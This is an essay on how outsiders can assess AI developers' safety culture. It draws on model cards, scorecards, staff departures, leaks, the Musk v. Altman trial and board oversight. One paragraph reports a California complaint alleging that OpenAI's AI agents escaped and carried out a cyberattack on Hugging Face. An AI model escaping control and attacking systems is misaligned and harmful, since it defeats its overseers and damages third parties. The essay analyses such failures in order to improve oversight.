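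A developer with a weak safety culture can still publish a complete model card on time. Its testers can get reassuring results by not trying hard enough to draw out what the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step, and that it had completed one round of tests three days late. These admissions resemble the near-miss reports that safety researchers welcome. However, Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and its remedy for the late tests included extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

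Unwelcome findings are more informative than reassuring ones because a company has less reason to invent them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that the possibility was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment had become more subjective than it would like. A company that only wanted to reassure readers would probably have omitted those caveats.

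### Promises about research, staff and computing power

Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept some of its promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can confirm that it kept the promise in that case. When the promised work is internal, the public has to take the company's word that it was done. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals in its published safety roadmap, one of which was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

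The number of safety staff a developer reports is weaker evidence of safety culture than it appears. In the evidence sheet for its previous index, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the Chinese developer Z.ai had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams, and that Z.ai preferred not to disclose the teams' mission and scope. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the staff study catastrophic risks or filter offensive language. The reader also needs to know the size of the whole technical staff, since 30 people would be 10% of 300 but 1% of 3,000. Even a large, well-defined team may have no influence over releases, and a company can enlarge it on paper by reclassifying engineers.

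The computing power a developer devotes to safety research is even harder for outsiders to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling highly capable AI, over four years. To check this, an outsider would need to know the total, the share the research team received and the rule for what counted. OpenAI did not publish regular accounts of these. An audited figure would be good evidence of safety culture, because researchers who want to train the next model compete for the same chips.

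Readers can also compare what executives say about risk with their companies' lobbying positions on bills, which are often public. The Future of Life Institute found conflicts between the two at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and its reviewers singled out OpenAI for opposing SB 53. A company may oppose a safety bill because it is badly drafted, so the stated objections matter. That explanation becomes less convincing if the company objects to one bill after another and never proposes an alternative.

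### Securities filings

Publicly traded companies make some of their statements under stricter rules. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta file annual and quarterly reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anyone can read these reports for free, and shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements that would matter to investors. A private company usually doesn't have to file such reports until it prepares to sell shares to the public.

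Readers can start with the section on risk factors, where a company lists what could harm its business. They can learn little about culture from a long list, because warnings help protect a company against later lawsuits, which gives careful and careless companies alike a reason to include them. Changes from one year to the next may be more useful, especially if a company reports that a problem it used to describe as possible has happened.

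A lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows which statements this liability covers. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders alleged that its executives already knew of a flaw that had exposed user data on the social network Google+. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed the claim about these statements to proceed but rejected claims based on the company's more general assurances, which it considered too vague to mislead investors. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

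By the same logic, a company takes little legal risk when it tells investors that it is committed to responsible AI, but more when it states that it tested every model before release. Liability makes such specific claims more credible, as does SB 53's separate ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but liability also gives companies a reason to avoid making them. And because securities law is meant to protect investors, a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue may never mention a skipped safety test in its filings unless it threatens the share price.

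### The AI Safety Index

Few people have time to make all these comparisons, but published scorecards cover some of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, using absolute standards and deciding individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Overall scores ranged from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

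The institute also sent the companies 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing and most of the others about outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The answers can include information that the companies have not published. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks earlier. Companies that did not answer the question avoided that criticism, although their practice may have been no better.

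The index includes a completed questionnaire among its indicators to encourage companies to reply. This rewards openness, but a company can earn the credit without changing how it works, and the institute cannot verify the answers.

The governance and accountability domain has one indicator for a company's legal structure and three for whistleblowing, including whether the company has published its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed. Reviewers found that several companies' records did not match their policies.

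Reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of information on DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. An F in this domain can therefore mean that a company behaved badly or that reviewers knew almost nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also warns that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture.

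In the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for the previous edition, the row on culture covers reporting channels, access to test summaries and lists of safety teams. It records that Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks did not mention internal reporting or protection from retaliation, though either company could have had both and described them elsewhere. The row contains a good deal of information about policies but almost none about whether anyone had used them.

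### Scoring frameworks against 65 criteria

The study by Stelling and colleagues is narrower. It covers only the frameworks and leaves out system cards and research papers, partly because these vary so much in depth. The researchers, working at the non-profit SaferAI, derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and gave firm commitments higher scores than discretionary ones.

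Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance each count for a quarter of the overall score. Within risk governance, decision-making counts for 25%, advice and challenge, audit, and oversight for 20% each, culture for 10%, and transparency for 5%. Culture therefore makes up 2.5% of the overall score.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria describe an ideal borrowed from much older industries, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires.

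Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge each one. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores may be too low for a company with strong internal practices and a thin document, and too high for one with a detailed document and poor follow-through. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. The criteria test whether a company describes a process, so a badly designed process can pass. The boundaries between scores also depend on judgement. Companies outside the leading group had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the researchers suggest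 that ambitious promises may be easier to publish when there is less pressure to carry them out.

### What 75% for "strong risk culture" measures

One of the three culture criteria is "The company has a strong risk culture". NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, scored highest on it, at 75%. Stelling and colleagues credited NVIDIA's framework for "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. The framework also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk.

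Although the criterion's title refers to the company, a framework qualifies if it includes a commitment to build a strong risk culture, or components of one such as training and drills. The score therefore measures how fully NVIDIA described such practices, not whether an engineer has ever delayed a product because of a risk or what a manager said when it happened. On the other two culture criteria, NVIDIA scored 25% for tone from the top and 10% for encouraging staff to speak up. A company would have trouble learning much from its interviews and drills if people did not feel free to speak up.

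NVIDIA's mention of safety drills is more useful than its mention of embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. Embedding such practices could mean almost anything, so nobody could show that the company had failed to do it, whereas whether a drill took place is a factual question. If NVIDIA published the dates of its drills, the problems they exposed and the fixes that followed, readers would have specific claims to check, and an auditor could confirm them from internal records.

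Wording about safety culture is also easy to copy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section on promoting "a healthy risk culture" in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It based the document mainly on the EU Code and released it into the public domain to help developers write their own frameworks. Offering a template is sensible, but it lets a company adopt a paragraph on culture with little effort. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio of such a paragraph is probably close to 1.

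The criterion accounts for about 0.8% of the overall score, so NVIDIA's 75% on it contributed only 0.6 percentage points to the company's overall score of 16%. A comparison with the AI Safety Index shows how misleading it could be to quote the 75% by itself as a measurement of the company's culture.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: culture | Stelling and colleagues: all risk governance | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability |
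|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 49% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 12% | C− |
| Meta | 3% | 15% | D+ |
| OpenAI | 20% | 35% | C |
| xAI | 58% | 16% | F |

The two scorecards differ sharply on xAI. They need not agree, because they used evidence from different dates and asked different questions. xAI's framework earned 58% for culture, the second-highest score of the twelve, with credit for protecting whistleblowers and for a possible survey of employees' views on future AI developments. The Future of Life Institute, however, found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. xAI also released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

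Agreement between the two scorecards is weaker evidence than it seems. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, although the institute's own panel gave the grades. Two low marks for the same framework may therefore come from a single reading of it.

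## What the public learns from departures, leaks and court records

A company writes its own safety framework, but it has much less control over what former staff post, what employees tell reporters and what lawyers read out in court. This material can describe actual decisions, which frameworks and system cards rarely do. However, the people who disclose it choose what to include, often for their own reasons.

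| Sign | How it becomes public | Usual delay | Who selects what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | The leaver posts a statement, or a reporter notices | Days, though the reasons may go back years | The leaver, within the limits of any contract |
| Dissolved or merged team | Company announcement or press report | Days to weeks | The company, or staff who talk to reporters |
| Leaked document or press account | An insider gives it to a reporter | Days to years | The source, then the editor |
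| Court record | A party files it, or lawyers present it at trial | Often years | The lawyers and the judge |
| Employee review | An employee posts it on a site such as Glassdoor | Days to months | The reviewer and the site's moderators |
| Job advertisement | The company posts it | None, since it comes before the hire | The company |

### Departures from 2024 to 2026

The best-known departures are from OpenAI in 2024. In May, both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, left within days of each other. Jan Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024).

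Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April, gave the only public count of these departures. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. He suspected that others who had left shared his view but said he could not speak for all of them.

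Later departures involved more companies and a wider range of complaints. The table lists some of them alongside those from 2024. The main sources for the later departures are the newsletter Memorandum, Tech Brew (2026), and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

| Leaver | Role | Public message | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
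| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led superalignment | Products had come before safety | He joined a rival, Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led superalignment | Confidence in OpenAI | He founded his own AI company |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safeguards research | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | He said the same of himself and of society |
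| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Research scientist | Objected to OpenAI's advertising plans | Her objection was not about severe risks |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, xAI, February 2026 | Co-founders | Friendly farewells | Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Researched how to train models | Anthropic and OpenAI were racing and "gambling with our lives" | He did not work on a safety team |

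The wording of Sharma's resignation letter, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), is too general to check. Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power is more useful, because an auditor could check it against OpenAI's 2023 promise.

A count of departing safety staff would leave out Coxon. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no rival would be as responsible, so they had to get there first. This is a claim about what Schein calls an underlying assumption.

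Two people who still led safety teams at Anthropic then backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both had more to lose than someone who had already resigned, which makes their statements stronger evidence than his. They also felt able to post, which is a mildly good sign about Anthropic. Neither described a specific occasion when the company had put speed before safety, so readers learned much more about what staff believed than about what managers did.

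News reports disagree on the date of the resignation. Nolan puts the post on a Monday, Huamani on the Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, on the Wednesday. The difference is harmless here, and anyone can check the original post. Readers can't do that when they know of a departure only from unnamed sources.

### When a departure counts as a sign

People leave every company, so a reader needs to know the normal rate of turnover before judging departures. The best public figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which calculated the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still with the company two years later. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

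If OpenAI's hires left at a steady rate, about 18% of them left each year. A safety staff of 100 with the same turnover would lose someone about every three weeks. A newspaper could therefore report a safety researcher's departure every month even if nothing unusual were happening.

OpenAI lost an unusual number of AGI safety staff in 2024. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures in eight months from a group of 30, which would have lost about four people at the company's ordinary rate. If each person had decided independently, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. But colleagues influence one another, and some may have followed Leike or John Schulman, a co-founder who also went to Anthropic. The figures are also one critic's estimate and depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety.

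The next step is to compare departures among safety staff with those from other teams at the same company over the same months. At OpenAI, the dismissal and return of the chief executive in November 2023 could have unsettled staff on every team. If a developer lost 40% of its safety researchers in a year and 15% of its other researchers, the difference could point to a cause specific to the safety teams, whereas a 40% loss in both groups would probably have a broader cause. SignalFire's figures cover all staff, and developers do not routinely publish separate figures for safety teams.

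Researchers may also leave because a rival offers them more money. Fortune (2026) describes elite researchers moving between rival laboratories for "life-changing paychecks". Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) counted 27 publicly reported moves between six laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026, including 12 by researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in 2025. Few people would read a move to Meta as a protest about safety, but a move to Anthropic is harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic was attractive both because of its reputation on safety and because it was growing fast and its shares might become very valuable.

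Former employees also differ in how freely they can speak, because a contract may forbid criticism and many still own shares in the company. In 2025, Todor Markov and eleven other former OpenAI employees filed a court brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Criticism that could cost the critic money is more credible than criticism from someone who has joined a competitor.

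A polite farewell is very weak evidence that all was well. Sutskever's is the clearest example. Testimony in the same lawsuit later showed that he had spent about a year considering his concerns about Sam Altman, the chief executive, and had sent a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. He may have changed his mind by the following May, when he left, but his farewell gave no hint of the memo.

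### Dissolved and merged teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. It dissolved the superalignment team when Leike left. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The company disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and gave the team's leader the title of chief futurist. Later that year, according to The Next Web, it merged safety into its research organisation as the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Gizmodo also reports that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left in 2025.

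OpenAI argued for the merger on the grounds that safety work belongs inside research. This is reasonable, because a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, while researchers who sit with the people training it can raise a problem months earlier. The risk is that the same manager then answers for both the deadline and the safety finding. Outsiders cannot tell from an organisation chart which effect is larger. They can learn more from whether the safety staff kept their computing power and their say over releases, and whether they can still take a concern above a manager who overrules them.

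Frequent reorganisation is a somewhat better sign than any one closure. Staff who change managers every year or so have trouble finishing long projects, and promises made to one team may lapse when that team is dissolved. But OpenAI was growing very quickly and reorganised many other parts of the company, so here too a reader would want to know how often its product teams changed.

Even basic facts can be disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that about two weeks earlier OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added the denial and admitted that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026),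 an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states the closure as fact.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed less than the headlines suggest. Both accept that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks such as biology and cyberattacks, but the Financial Times called this the end of the team and OpenAI did not. In denying the report, OpenAI also said that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, whom it had not previously named as its head of safety. Readers can now check whether OpenAI's later system cards still give one overall judgement of the risks or only separate reports from each specialist.

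### Leaked material and press accounts

Leaks reach the public sooner than court records, and they can show what managers tell staff when they are not writing for outsiders. In December 2025, Altman sent employees a "code red" memo that called for improving ChatGPT in response to competition from Google and Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2026). The memo shows how seriously OpenAI's leadership took its rivals. A reader can't treat it as evidence about safety culture without knowing what staff put aside for the new work, because shortening the tests for the next model would matter far more than delaying a shopping feature.

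A reporter usually cannot publish enough detail for readers to judge a source, because the detail might identify the person. Estimates also tend to lose their caveats as others repeat them. In August 2024, Goldman cited Kokotajlo for the estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. By October, Fortune (2024) wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a larger group that would include people who worked on the safety of existing products. A reader who found both articles might take the second as confirmation of the first.

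### What *Musk v. Altman* exposed

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Companies cannot easily refuse. In a copyright case in 2025, a judge rejected most of OpenAI's confidentiality claims and ordered it to hand over Slack messages and emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The opposing lawyers may see thousands of pages, but the public sees only what they file openly, what the judge unseals and what comes up at trial.

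Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial in spring 2026, witnesses described how OpenAI had treated its Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified on video that Sam Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who then ran the department. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, so the public learned of her sworn account about two and a half years after the events.

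Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on safety policy, described a second episode, in which Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. Campbell said the model posed no great risk but OpenAI needed to set strong precedents, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Lopatto reported from the courtroom that Helen Toner, a former director, said the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

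Readers of OpenAI's publications could learn that it reviewed models before release, but not that a business partner had given users access to a model before the review, or that two senior executives had disagreed about whether a review was necessary. Both episodes concern what happened when a safety procedure stood in the way of a product. Campbell's account is more convincing in one respect, because she volunteered that the immediate danger was small.

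Murati's account warrants more caution. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and she founded a competing company after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever's memo to the directors had already included screenshots about the same dispute, but he testified that they came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon. The memo and her account are therefore largely one person's evidence, although screenshots from the time are more reliable than later recollections.

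The court's purpose also limited what came out. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The lawyers had to leave out much that did not bear on the charitable mission, so it isn't very reassuring that few safety reviews came up, even though Musk's side had every reason to look for the worst examples. For the same reason, the outcome is weak evidence about safety culture. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but neither had to decide whether the company's safety reviews were adequate.

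### The aggrieved and the newsworthy

Leavers' posts, leaks and lawsuits all overrepresent people with a complaint. A researcher who persuades managers to postpone a release has no reason to resign or sue, and the delay would not make headlines. Musk stood to gain from damage to a competitor, as OpenAI argued throughout the case. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own xAI. Her main testimony alone would give readers a good example of a lapse at OpenAI but no way to compare it with xAI.

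Some companies also get more scrutiny than others. OpenAI is famous and has faced a rich opponent in court who could demand its documents. No comparable trial has made internal documents from DeepSeek or Mistral public, so a longer list of known lapses at OpenAI does not show that it had more lapses than they did.

Lawsuits also repeat one another's allegations. Two lawsuits filed by users or their families in June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), contain almost the same passage. Both quote Leike's 2024 post and allege that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week. Both also quote an unnamed employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Tech Policy Press describes a similar allegation, about safety staff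 who wanted more time, in an earlier suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. The later complaints add almost nothing unless they include new documents or witnesses.

A complaint contains allegations, which plaintiffs often write before seeing any internal records. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out that July against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the company's internal culture and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing signs matters for assessing safety culture, because staff who missed a sign may have had poor monitoring tools, whereas staff who saw it and carried on had decided that something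 else mattered more. Discovery could produce messages that show which happened, but perhaps not for years.

People with grievances are still worth listening to, because they are often the only ones with both the knowledge and a reason to speak, and a specific claim can be true whatever the motive behind it. It makes sense to give most weight to details that others could confirm or refute, and to admissions that hurt the speaker's own side.

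### Employee reviews and job advertisements

Reviews on sites such as Glassdoor come from a wider range of staff than resignation letters do, and research on other industries found that they can help predict corporate violations. They are less useful for frontier developers. A safety group of 16 people may produce one or two reviews a year, and the author of a frank one would be easy to identify. At Google and Meta, most reviewers do not work on frontier models. Readers will probably learn more from a sudden rise across a whole AI division in complaints about deadlines or managers who punish bad news than from the few reviews that mention safety.

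Companies write their own job advertisements, but they have a reason to be accurate because the people they hire will soon find out whether the description was true. An advertisement for a head of safety testing may state whom the person reports to and whether they decide on releases or only advise. Frameworks are often vaguer about both. Companies usually take advertisements down once they fill the post, so readers need to save copies of these too.

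Job advertisements are most useful when read alongside a departure. If a developer loses its head of safety testing and advertises the same job with the same powers a week later, it probably intends to keep the function. If the new post is more junior and reports to the head of product, the company has reduced the role's independence, whatever it said when the previous holder left. Advertisements don't show whether the company hired anyone, however, and a post that keeps reappearing could mean either growth or a series of resignations.

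## What board members can see

Directors can ask for documents that the public would see only after a leak or a lawsuit. They can read the full risk report behind a system card, compare the money and computing power that safety teams requested with what they received, and read internal staff complaints. A board that reviews launches can also find out whether tests were unfinished when management chose the release date.

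Directors get most of their information about safety from the managers they oversee. The staff who write the risk report, draw up the budget and investigate complaints usually work for the chief executive. A tester's serious doubt may get a paragraph in the team's report and a line in the executive summary, then be left out of the board's slides.

### What OpenAI's directors said they did not know

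On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications", which hindered its work, according to KION. Nearly all the staff demanded his return, and on 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had wanted him out, then left the board.

Both have since described things they say Altman kept from them or misrepresented. Toner said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She later testified that she had been accustomed to directors not knowing about such things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). The board's not being told about the launch is weak evidence by itself, since a company may not think to brief directors on a product it expects to stay small.

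The allegations about safety reviews are more serious. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes Toner as saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports, for example, that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. A director who received the committee's minutes directly could have checked this immediately.

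Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on Hagey's book, recounts that in summer 2023 an OpenAI board member heard by chance that something was wrong with the company's Startup Fund. The board took months to learn that Altman owned the fund. It was better informed about a proposed deal with Helion, an energy company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board knew of this interest and that the two men did not vote, ABC7 News reported. She still had a bad feeling about the deal, but she had the relevant facts to judge it.

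The board's most important information came from Altman's colleagues. Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, called Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati. Sutskever's memo to the independent directors accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Such behaviour is particularly hard for a board to notice because each listener hears a consistent story until they compare it with what others were told.

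McCauley made the most direct claim about culture. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Her account was second-hand, and both she and Toner had lost a power struggle with Altman. He rejected the testimony that he was dishonest.

### What the commissioned review concluded

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of their findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had described their reasons accurately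 and had acted within their discretion. But they also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding about safety seems to conflict with the trial evidence. According to TechCrunch, the release of GPT-4 in India before its safety review was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Both accounts can be true if the directors worried less about that model than about whether management was honest with them. But trust and safety are hard for a board to separate. Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company", as BGR reported, and a director who cannot believe management's reports about safety reviews doesn't know whether the reviews are working.

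The review is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had a strong safety culture. The published findings explain why the directors acted, but they don't cover how staff weighed safety against deadlines or settle whether Altman misinformed the board about the GPT-4 approvals. OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). OpenAI had also rehired Altman before the review began, so reversing that decision would have been awkward for the new board if the findings were bad.

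The criticism that the old board made no full inquiry is still fair. Its members could have asked outside lawyers to compare Altman's statements with the company's records before they dismissed him. They would then have depended less on a few unhappy executives and had more evidence to show the staff.

David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and falsely tells others that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. But his reasoning fits the definition of safety culture, because staff who see a manager skip a review without consequences learn that the next one matters little.

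Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, answered Toner's criticism in 2024 partly by pointing out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That figure is weak evidence about safety culture. The dismissal coincided with an offer to buy shares from employees, who stood to lose money if the company fell apart. Sutskever also signed the letter supporting Altman, despite having written the memo against him. He testified that he signed to try to save the company, so his signature was not a sign of confidence in Altman.

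### Board committees and Anthropic's trust

After the review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors and several new board committees. In May 2024 it added a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman. That September it made the committee independent of management and appointed Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, to lead it. OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

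Kolter's background matters because a director can't object to a poor test without recognising that it is poor. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified in the Musk case, had worried that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, strengthened the committee's position in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and needed the two officials not to object. Under the terms they agreed with OpenAI:

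- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the foundation and can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings and receive the safety information its directors get.

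These terms increase the committee's power more than its knowledge. If management leaves a failed test out of the papers for the company's board, the chair, who has a right to the same papers, will not learn of it from them. The two boards also overlap. Taylor chaired both in May 2026, according to ABC7 News, so he was overseeing a company whose board he led.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, consists of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed the trust so that this share would grow to a majority. The trustees can therefore replace directors who ignore safety, but they are further from the daily work than the directors are. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

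The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework let employees report possible violations anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, who had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. Trends are useful to directors because ten minor violations under the same deadline may be more informative than a single serious one. But the executive decided which cases were substantial. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which could help here by giving trustees a second opinion on what management wrote.

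### What the law adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives directors a source of information that management does not entirely control. It requires large frontier developers to let covered employees, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, report certain dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The developer must share these reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person.

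Under the exception, an accusation against the chief executive should still reach the rest of the board. But it also reaches the chief executive's closest colleagues among the officers, and in a team of a dozen people the details may be enough to identify who made it. The law does not specify whether directors must see the original text or only a summary. A company would comply if it reported to its board at the start of one quarter and the end of the next, but a warning could wait nearly six months, by which time the company might have released the model.

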